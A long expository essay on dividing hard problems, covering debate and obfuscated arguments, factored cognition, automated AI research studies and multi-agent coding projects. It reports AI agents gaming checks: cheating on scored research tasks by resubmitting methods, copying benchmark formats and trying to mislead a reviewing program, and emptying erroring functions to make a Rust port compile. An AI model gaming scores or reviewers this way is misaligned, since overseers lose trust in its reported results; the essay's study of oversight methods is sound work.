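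Some of this agreement may come from faulty tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will tend to agree and be marked wrong together, which would make accurate models look more correlated than they are. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists such flaws among the possible causes of the shared errors in its small test of 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed the same six questions, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both were usually confident in it. With only a dozen shared errors to analyse, the result was not statistically significant.

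The studies all use whole questions or judgments, where models may share a mistaken belief picked up in training. Most errors by MAKER's agents were slips in reading or copying, which seldom recurred on a second attempt. Cutting a task into tiny steps may therefore make errors more independent as well as rarer, but only if the steps are too simple for a mistaken belief to affect. For errors that do recur, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using different models, though they tested neither.

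*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much accuracy a vote can lose when such beliefs matter. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. Fifteen people guessing independently on a test with four options would include a right answer 98.7 per cent of the time, so the 98.4 per cent is weak evidence of what the models knew. But anyone with a reliable way to check each answer could have reached 98.4 per cent with these models, whether the right answers came from knowledge or from luck.

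## Steps that cannot be judged on their own

Many problems offer no reliable check on a single step. Sometimes partial progress gives no signal. As with Simon's silent lock, a website shows the same error message for a password with eleven of its twelve characters right as for a random guess. Sometimes the value of a step depends on later ones. A software team has to decide in its first week how to store customer records, but whether that choice was good depends on the features it adds over the next two years. And sometimes a step is already right or wrong, but whoever judges it doesn't know enough to tell. A patient cannot assess a surgeon's argument for one operation over another, although a second surgeon might do so in a minute.

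These gaps need different remedies. More guesses help with the password, because a complete guess is easy to test. The software team can build a quick prototype or draw on experience with similar products, though neither is as reliable as waiting two years. The patient needs help with understanding. Several researchers have proposed giving judges this kind of help by splitting one hard judgment into many easy ones.

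### Many small pieces of thinking

Factored cognition is the proposal to answer hard questions by dividing the thinking into many small, separate pieces, each done with little context. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the transcript of a 2018 talk, presents it as a contribution to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Ought was a non-profit that also tried the idea with human participants.

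The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version in *Humans Consulting HCH*. He imagines a person with a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would. The imitated person has such a machine too, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name is recursive, like the process.

Suppose someone has an hour to decide whether a city should build a tram line. They ask one copy of themselves how many people would ride it and another what it would cost. The copy working on the cost asks more copies about rails, wages and land. If everyone asks ten questions, six levels of copies contain more than 1.1 million people, none of whom thinks for more than an hour. Christiano considered HCH the best precise model he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also called it "a pretty problematic model".

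Nobody can copy a person like this, but developers could train a language model to behave like the whole tree, using a method called iterated amplification. Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano on these methods, explained it in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021). A first model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes on larger tasks and passes parts of them to that model, and a second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. Each repetition adds a level to the tree.

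Factored cognition and HCH both assume that people can do and judge small steps without understanding the whole. The questions at the bottom of the tree must be easy enough to answer reliably in an hour. Higher up, people must ask the right questions and notice when an answer is wrong. They can ask more copies to check a suspicious answer, but this helps only if the checking can also be divided into small steps. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that nobody knows whether any person, working an hour at a time, could reach superintelligent performance in this way.

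Even if the assumption holds, it mainly helps a judge who lacks understanding. Copies can think through what the consequences of a way of storing customer records might be, but they can't observe those consequences.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a related method called debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges only a small part of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version differs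 from the documented one. A person can check which version is installed without reading the rest of the code.

This saves the debaters from writing out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who works in polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE. An extra rule that lets debaters cross-examine earlier copies of each other extends this to NEXP.

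*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions. The researchers chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges could follow an argument without knowing the answer. The researchers found remedies for several tricks, such as evasive answers and ambiguous claims. They found none for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can say where the argument fails.

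Such arguments are surprisingly easy to build. Suppose *F* is false and a dishonest debater wants to prove it. The debater picks some statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together they imply *F*. Exactly one is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. The debater can then support each of these claims with two more. To support a claim *C*, the debater picks a new uncertain statement *B* and claims both that *B* implies *C* and that, if *B* implies *C*, then *C* is true. (Here "*B* implies *C*" is false only when *B* is true and *C* is false.) If *C* is true, both new claims are true. If *C* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether *B* is true. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

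Now take an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right, and suppose one is false. The judge can assess any single step correctly, but a step chosen at random exposes the flaw with a probability of only 0.001. The judge would have to check 500 different steps for an even chance of finding it, and 950 for a 95 per cent chance. Finding nothing wrong is also poor evidence that the argument is sound. If the judge starts by thinking that one flaw and no flaw are equally likely, then after *k* steps without a flaw the probability of a flaw is

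$$\frac{1000-k}{2000-k}$$

After 100 steps it is still 47 per cent, and after 900 steps it is 9 per cent.

Checking steps at random would work much better if a wrong conclusion required many errors. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be false, a judge who checked thirty at random would find at least one false step about 96 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws don't matter.

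Machines can check every step of a thousand-step argument, much as MAKER's agents voted on a million moves, but they cannot do this when the argument is too long to write out. Suppose two debaters know from a quick test that a 617-digit number is not prime, but one dishonestly claims that it is. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. If the number is the product of two different primes, exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. When the opponent challenges a range, the dishonest debater divides it into 1,000 smaller ranges, and so on. An opponent who picked the right range every time would find the smaller prime after about a hundred rounds, but factoring such numbers is so hard that encryption relies on the difficulty.

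Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. Failing to find the flaw would then be weak evidence that there was none. They expect more trouble from arguments in ordinary language. They could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, and could not distinguish those arguments from honest ones.

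Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. One honest argument had about thirty claims even though the researchers had written out only part of it, and the largest gap between the debaters' probabilities for any claim at the end of a branch was about 100 per cent versus 96 per cent. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to favour the honest side, and the researchers thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

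One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious type, but the reply was that an expert may be unable to justify the suspicion to a layperson. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy without being able to explain why. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that some problems need concepts that the individual workers lack.

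The evidence for this problem is limited to debates among people in one project, mostly about physics. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the problem also affects iterated amplification, because a model may divide a question into parts it cannot answer, and nobody can detect this without examining the whole tree of subquestions.

### Prover-estimator debate

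Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
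3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains points for having predicted the direction of the change and loses points for having predicted the opposite.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to judge directly, and the prover gains or loses points according to how far the estimator's probability was from that verdict.

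The prover also gets a small initial reward if its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate.

Suppose a dishonest prover presents the 1,000-step argument with one false step. The estimator correctly gives the conclusion a probability of zero but cannot locate the flaw. When the prover divides the argument into ten groups of 100 steps, the estimator gives each group a 10 per cent chance of containing the flaw. That chance falls to 1 per cent for each group of ten steps and 0.1 per cent for each single step. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. In the last round, a person checks one step, which the estimator rated 99.9 per cent likely to be true. If the prover claimed that this estimate was too low, it gains 0.001 points in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 points in the other, for an average of zero.

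But a dishonest estimator can do the same to a sound argument. It can deny a true conclusion, spread its doubt evenly over 1,000 true steps, and lose only 0.001 points when a person confirms one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success to an honest prover only if the argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of coming out wrong, however these errors are related. The division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

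$$P(\text{conclusion comes out wrong})\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

The smaller ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on any one subclaim. An argument of 1,000 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 1,000, because a 0.1 per cent chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 600 out of 900 studies do. The majority disappears only if 150 of those 600 turn out to be wrong. If the 150 are picked at random, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being among them, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 9,000 studies in the same proportions.

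An honest prover with a stable argument and correct answers to all the subclaims can secure a positive average reward against any estimator, however powerful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that for every dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable. An unstable argument therefore makes debate less useful, because the judge may reject a correct answer, but the judge is still protected against false ones.

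Stability also determines how many debates developers need for training. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round so that a late correction outweighs earlier losses. Getting a useful signal takes roughly ρ<sup>d</sup> debates, where *d* is the number of rounds in each debate. With three rounds and ten subclaims per claim, developers need about 64 debates if ρ is 4. If all ten subclaims must hold, ρ is 10 and they need about 1,000, which is no better than checking steps at random.

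The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. In the proof, the extra work grows with 2<sup>3q</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round, because the estimator must consider every combination of true and false subclaims. This factor is 64 with two subclaims and about a billion with ten. It is an upper limit, and a practical estimator might need much less.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will produce one. The procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to construct it requires the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Their guarantees concern average rewards, so a judge can still be wrong about a particular question. They don't know whether stability is necessary or how many practical problems have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs usually lack them, and the researchers suggest checking those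 proofs with software. The method also relies on the person in the last round to judge correctly, so systematic human errors could undermine it.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three additional authors found and fixed the error. The 2025 version also tried to make arguments stable by taking majority votes over independent pieces of evidence, although nobody could verify that the evidence was independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* argues that correlated evidence can make this approach fail, though according to the post, no specialist has checked the argument. The 2026 revision leaves the approach out.

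Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the method to other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a comment, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide questions into parts.

### AI research with and without a score

Two studies published in 2026 tested Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 on research tasks. In one, agents received a score after every attempt, while in the other they had to decide for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing.

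Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to find training methods that reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

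Scores rose for all ten faults, and each top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For seven of the faults, the researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. However, the human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not improve it after seeing a score. The agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts, so luck also inflated its score. The comparison therefore shows the value of feedback at least as much as the ability of the agents.

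Sharing results may also have helped. In one run on giving in to mistaken beliefs, agents who could read one another's results closed 23.3 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, while agents who could not closed 17.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once and call the result suggestive.

A score is useful only if it measures the right thing. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to measure.

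Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers that some of the study's co-authors had written with others and submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that its data have changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the language model, and separate funds for experiments. It could also create other agents to help. The original authors then graded the agent's paper on a scale from 1 to 6.

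They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, apart from one software bug that the researchers had to fix. The agents also reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents failed mainly in deciding which ideas to pursue. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never returned to the search, though it had about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. A test that is too small can make a good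 idea look bad, and the agents never ran the larger experiments that might have shown which ideas were good.

The agents did get some feedback from other AI systems, which reviewed their drafts. In fifteen rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they noticed many of the faults that the human authors later criticised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Learning that the papers were not good enough did not lead them to a better idea. The results also do not show that AI reviewers can recognise good research, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

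Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tabular data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, while the earlier agents had left more than half of theirs unspent.

Two questions are very little evidence. If agents could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions, they would still fail on both about one time in four. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, two failures rule out only success rates above 78 per cent. Before the experiment, twelve of the paper's co-authors estimated the agents' chance of reaching at least a weak acceptance. Their median estimate was 30 per cent, so two rejections were unsurprising.

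The grading was not blind either. The original authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence. They published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation, and they plan further tests with more questions and newer models.

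Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of a score. Chen and colleagues compared agents with untrained models and with human ideas that nobody had been able to refine, while Kirgis and colleagues judged agents by the standard of a leading conference. An attempt took half an hour in one study and could take days in the other. Neither study had people and agents work on the same open question with equal time, money and feedback.

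## Finding a way to divide the problem

The ten dials on Simon's safe were visible on its door. Most problems don't have parts that are this easy to see, so whoever divides them must first decide what to count as a part. This choice can determine whether the problem is divisible.

Suppose two workers control one number each and want to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$f=x^2+y^2+2cxy$$

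The constant *c*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the two numbers depend on each other. The lowest value of *f* is 0, where both numbers are 0. But the best *x* for a given *y* is −*cy*, and the best *y* for a given *x* is −*cx*, so if the workers take turns, each round multiplies both numbers by *c*². The error falls by three quarters per round when *c* = 0.5, but by only 2 per cent when *c* = 0.99. In the second case, if *y* starts at −10, the first worker sets *x* to 9.9 and the second moves *y* to −9.801. They need about 35 rounds to halve the error and 344 to cut it to a thousandth.

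Now describe the same problem with two other numbers, *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y*. A little algebra gives

$$f=\frac{1+c}{2}\,u^2+\frac{1-c}{2}\,v^2$$

No term contains both *u* and *v*, so one worker can set *u* to zero while the other sets *v* to zero. They finish in one round without communicating, whatever the value of *c*. The quantity *f* is the same as before, so the interdependence came from describing it with *x* and *y*. Treewidth also depends on the description, because it measures the links between the parts someone has chosen.

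When a bathroom sink has separate hot and cold taps, each tap changes both the temperature and the flow, so people go back and forth between them. A mixer tap has one movement for temperature and another for flow.

Describing the choices differently can also remove a trap. The two specialists who each chose between versions A and B earned 5 for AA, 10 for BB and nothing for a mixture, and they got stuck at AA. Suppose instead that one worker chooses the version of the first part, and the other chooses whether the second part matches it. Matching always earns more than not matching, and B never earns less than A. Starting from AA, the first worker can switch to B, and because the second worker has chosen to match, the second part also changes to B and the product earns 10.

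In both examples, though, the new workers need wider powers than the old ones. The worker who controls *u* has to move *x* and *y* together, and the one who chooses the version changes both parts of the product. If *x* and *y* belong to different departments, a firm has to reorganise before it can use the better description.

Someone also has to find the right way to divide the problem. With two numbers, the symmetry of the formula makes it easy to see. A similar bowl-shaped function of 1,000 numbers can have links between all 499,500 pairs, and it also separates completely when written in terms of the right combinations of those numbers. But a computer that has worked out those combinations has already done nearly all the arithmetic needed to find the lowest point directly. Finding the division is therefore worth the effort mainly when people can reuse it on many problems with the same links.

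### Dominoes on a chessboard

If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining 62 squares? Answering this by trial and error requires a huge search. Dominoes can cover a complete chessboard in 12,988,816 ways, and on the board with missing corners, enormous numbers of arrangements fail only near the end.

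The colours of the squares make the search unnecessary. Opposite corners have the same colour, say white, so removing them leaves 32 black squares and 30 white ones. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, and no arrangement can work.

In *Apply All, Prove Once*, Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) use the puzzle to test how compactly computers can prove that something is impossible. They assign a yes-or-no variable to each place where a domino might lie and require that exactly one domino cover each square. Resolution, a standard method of proof, combines two statements at a time. For example, it infers "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P or R". Any resolution proof for this puzzle must grow exponentially with the size of the board. On a 20 × 20 board, the leading solver Kissat produced a proof of more than 65 million statements.

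Short proofs become possible when a proof can introduce variables that are not in the original description. Bryant and colleagues add variables that count colours one column at a time. The missing corner leaves the first column with one more black square than white. Vertical dominoes cover equal numbers of each, so the dominoes that extend into the second column must cover one more black square than white in the first. In the second column they cover one more white square than black, which again leaves one extra black square, and this repeats in each column across the board. The last column is also missing a white corner, so it has two extra black squares. There is no further column for dominoes to extend into, so these squares cannot all be covered.

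This argument is easy to divide. Eight people could check it on an ordinary board, each taking one column and passing on only the surplus. The proofs record just the surplus's remainder after division by 3, which is enough. If the eight people ignored the colours, they would have to pass on a list of the possible patterns of protruding dominoes. A column has 256 conceivable patterns on an ordinary board and over a million on a 20 × 20 board.

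With the counters, Bryant and colleagues kept their proofs under a million statements for boards up to 140 × 140. Because the surplus crosses every column for the same reason, they could also prove a single lemma about a strip of columns and apply it to each strip. A refined version raised the limit to 384 × 384. The researchers supplied the counters and strips themselves, so their results show how much a good description shortens a proof, but not whether a solver can discover one.

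The puzzle is also hard only for certain methods. A general algorithm for pairing members of two groups solves it quickly when the black squares are treated as one group and the white squares as the other. But someone first has to notice that the puzzle is a pairing problem.

### Can a group share the search for a description?

Herbert Simon returned to this question in 1990, when he and Craig Kaplan published a study of how people find the colour argument. According to *What makes an insight problem?*, theories of ordinary problem solving have generally failed to explain insight, but theirs is an exception. Kaplan and Simon thought that people search for a new description of a problem much as they search for a solution, using rules of thumb to narrow the search. One useful rule is to look for whatever stays the same in every failed attempt. For example, anyone who places 30 dominoes on the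 mutilated board will always have two black squares left over.

A group could share this search to some extent by having its members try different descriptions. Only one member would have to succeed, because that member could explain the colour argument to the others in two sentences and they could check it in a minute. This is like the million people with copies of the silent lock, except that nobody has a list of possible descriptions to divide among the members.

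Subgoals offer another way to share the search. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. These probabilities should have several properties. For instance, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and about 30 per cent of the statements given a probability of 30 per cent should turn out to be true. According to a second-hand account in an online discussion of how to divide up AI alignment research, Garrabrant first invented systems that each had one property, then systems that combined more and more of them, and finally one that had them all.

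The finished method imposes a single condition on its probabilities instead of using a separate component for each property. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement proves true. It sets the prices so that no trader whose strategy a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. If a statement and its negation together cost 80 cents, a trader could buy both and gain 20 cents each time. If statements priced at 30 cents came true 70 per cent of the time, a trader could buy them all and gain an average of 40 cents per share. Either fault would allow unlimited profits if it persisted, so both must disappear in the long run.

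If several people had each found a system with one of these properties, they could not have combined the systems to get logical induction. Each system would still have shown that its property was achievable and suggested how to achieve it. Someone who understood all of them would then have had to come up with the idea of the market.

Another participant in that discussion objected that a list of subgoals can cover everything a solution needs and still be a poor way to divide the work. If each subgoal involves the same few components, teams pursuing different subgoals will keep changing one another's work. This objection is strong when the list is used to organise the building of a system, but weaker when it is used to look for ideas, since people can still learn from a discarded system. The history of logical induction gives only limited support to the second use, because it is a recollection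 about one researcher and doesn't show whether several people could have shared his subgoals.

### Twenty-two million small questions

Some research questions are lists of smaller questions from the start. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a collaboration of more than fifty people who settled 22,028,942 such smaller questions. The project began in September 2024 and reached its main goal in April 2025.

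The Equational Theories Project studied operations that combine two things into one, as addition does. A law is an equation that an operation obeys for all inputs, such as the commutative law, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*. There are 4,694 distinct laws that use the operation at most four times, and the project set out to determine, for every pair, whether the first law implies the second. For example, the commutative law does not imply the associative law, (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *z* = *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *z*). Taking the average of two numbers is commutative, because their order doesn't matter, but it is not associative. Averaging 0 with 0, and then the result with 4, gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

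Each question has a definite answer that doesn't depend on how the others are answered, and some answers settle many other questions. If one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. An operation that obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 refutes 459,400 implications at once. The largest group of equivalent laws has 1,496 members, all of which hold only when there is a single element. Every law holds in that case, so each of these 1,496 laws implies all the others. These implications make up about 86 per cent of the 8.2 million true ones.

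Contributors needed direct proofs for only 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations. Lean, software that verifies proofs step by step, checked them all. Other programs derived the remaining answers from these, though Lean could in principle have done this too.

Lean made it possible for strangers to share the work. Mathematicians usually collaborate in small groups whose members read one another's arguments, and even the open Polymath projects relied on people to review contributions. Bolan and colleagues could not have reviewed millions of results this way. With Lean, a contributor's reputation hardly matters, because a small, well-tested program checks every inference. But even a flawless proof is useless if the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Lean cannot check this, so people still have to read the statements.

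Software such as Lean also lets a large group divide the work on a single long proof. The organisers usually start from a known proof and write a blueprint, which breaks it into definitions and lemmas. For each lemma, the blueprint gives a precise statement, a sketch of the proof and a list of the earlier lemmas it uses. A chart shows which lemmas contributors have finished. Someone who takes the seventh lemma needs the statements of the earlier ones but not their proofs, and can assume those statements before anybody has checked them. Twenty people can therefore work on a chain of twenty lemmas at the same time, even if the person who found the proof had to work them out in order.

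The Equational Theories Project could not begin this way because nobody had the proofs. Progress often came when a contributor thought of a new kind of construction, which automated provers could then apply to many pairs of laws. The general techniques all failed on about two dozen refutations. The hardest was showing that law 1729 does not imply law 817, which took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The contributors did write a blueprint for this proof, but revised it repeatedly as they worked out the details. In a version of the project restricted to finite sets, one question and its mirror image are still open.

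The organisers chose the problem because it suited crowds and computers. The project's success is therefore good evidence that Lean can coordinate many contributors on a problem that has separate questions, but poor evidence of how common such problems are in mathematics.

### Sixteen agents and one kernel

Programmers can often create local checks by writing tests. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how he had 16 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux for three types of processor.

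No agent was in charge. Each claimed a task by placing a text file in a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes with the others' and then took another task. This worked well while hundreds of tests were failing, since each agent could pick a different one. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small program, such as a database.

Then the sixteen agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which Carlini calls "one giant task". They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so the extra agents no longer helped.

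Carlini's solution used GCC, a compiler that already handled the kernel. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, that selection was fine. If it failed, the test recompiled some of the selected files with GCC and tried again. If one file in 1,024 is at fault, halving the number of possible files each time finds it in ten attempts. Agents that started from different selections tended to find different bugs, so they could work in parallel again.

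On Simon's silent lock, this would be like having someone set nine of the dials correctly, so that you can test the tenth by trying the handle. Only someone who already knows the combination could set those nine. GCC could serve as a reference because people had long ago solved the problem the agents were working on.

Even this method did not fully divide the problem. Some pairs of files worked when the new compiler compiled either one alone but failed when it compiled both, and 1,024 files form more than half a million pairs. Carlini had to add delta debugging, which shrinks a failing set of files until only those responsible are left.

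He specified some of the design before the agents started, then spent most of his effort on their tests. He collected existing test suites, wrote scripts to build real programs, and added checks when he saw the agents make mistakes. The agents chose their own tasks, but a person found the way to divide the work that got them past the kernel.

The compiler also has serious limits. It relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before, and Carlini could not fully correct this. The tests had separated the bugs, but the parts of the compiler still depended on one another.

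Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the agents' code. According to Willison's (2026) summary, he concluded that AI now automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Translating a finished program is easier to divide than writing a new one. Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated this code into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The work ran from 3 to 14 May 2026, cost about $165,000 and used about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents active at once. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

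The old code's 1,448 files provided a way to divide the work, and an agent translating one file could see exactly what the new version had to do. But many choices had to agree across files, such as how to represent a certain type of data, or which part of the program should free a piece of memory. Before translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing rules for these choices with Claude. This discussion produced a porting guide. Agents then examined every data structure in the program and wrote a second guide, on memory. The guides settled many questions that translators would otherwise have had to ask one another.

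Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without any changes. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made corrections. Sumner tried this on three files before starting on the rest.

The agents still interfered with one another. Within two minutes of the start of the full run, some had used commands that set aside or discarded changes in the copy of the code they all shared. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four copies. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they did so by emptying functions that caused errors instead of fixing them, and he had to tell the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

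The old program was a less useful guide to one part of the division. Zig had compiled it as a single unit, but Sumner wanted about 100 separate packages so that the Rust version would compile faster. Rust packages cannot depend on one another in a circle, and the old code was full of such circles. Sumner had tried to remove them beforehand but had not gone far enough, so he had agents work out where each piece of the entangled code should go and write down the plan, which other agents carried out. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, already sorted by package and file, which 64 agents could fix in parallel. Here the agents did find much of the division themselves, but they had a complete, working program to study, and Sumner had told them what kind of division he wanted.

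The new version passed every test on all six combinations of operating system and processor before Sumner adopted it. Users and developers have since found 19 faults that the old version did not have, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line checked a condition and also updated a list. Zig ran the line every time, but Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program, so the list was never updated. An agent comparing the two files line by line could easily miss this difference.

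Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used one of the company's models before it was released. Some outside evidence that the new code is in use comes from Willison, who searched the installed program of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. This confirms that Anthropic relies on the translation, but not how many engineers the work would otherwise have needed.

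Someone building the first program of its kind would have no old files to hand out and no existing behaviour to test against. They would have to draw the boundaries between a hundred packages before knowing what each one needed from the others.

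## What crowds of people have and have not solved

Psychologists have studied how well groups of people divide work they do not fully understand. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), Ivan Steiner distinguished divisible tasks, which a group can split into subtasks, from unitary tasks, which it cannot. On a unitary task, every member attempts the whole, and the result depends on how the group combines the attempts. When people pull on a rope, their efforts add up. When roped climbers cross a glacier, the slowest sets the pace. When a group has to answer a riddle, one member who knows the answer may be enough. *Matching or Crashing?* (2015) lists another kind, compensatory tasks, in which the group's product is the average of its members' judgments.

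Steiner measured a group against what its members could achieve if they combined their abilities perfectly, and called the shortfall process loss. This loss can be large even when the task requires no discussion. In rope-pulling trials by the French engineer Max Ringelmann, eight people pulling together exerted only about half the total force of their separate pulls.

### When one right answer is enough

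A member who knows the answer to a riddle helps the group only if the others accept it. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied when groups accept correct answers, and in 1986 he and Alan Ellis set out four conditions under which members can demonstrate that an answer is correct. The group must share a system of reasoning, such as algebra, and have enough information to solve the problem with it. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has it must have the ability, time and motivation to explain it.

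On mathematical problems that met these conditions, groups usually answered correctly if even one member did. On verbal analogies and general knowledge questions, where it is harder to show that an answer is right, groups usually needed two correct members who supported each other.

Suppose each of five people has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, independently of the others. A group that needs only one member to solve it will succeed 83 per cent of the time, but a group that needs at least two will succeed only 47 per cent of the time. Neither kind of group is likely to solve a problem that only one person in a thousand can solve, because a group of five will include such a person about once in 200 times.

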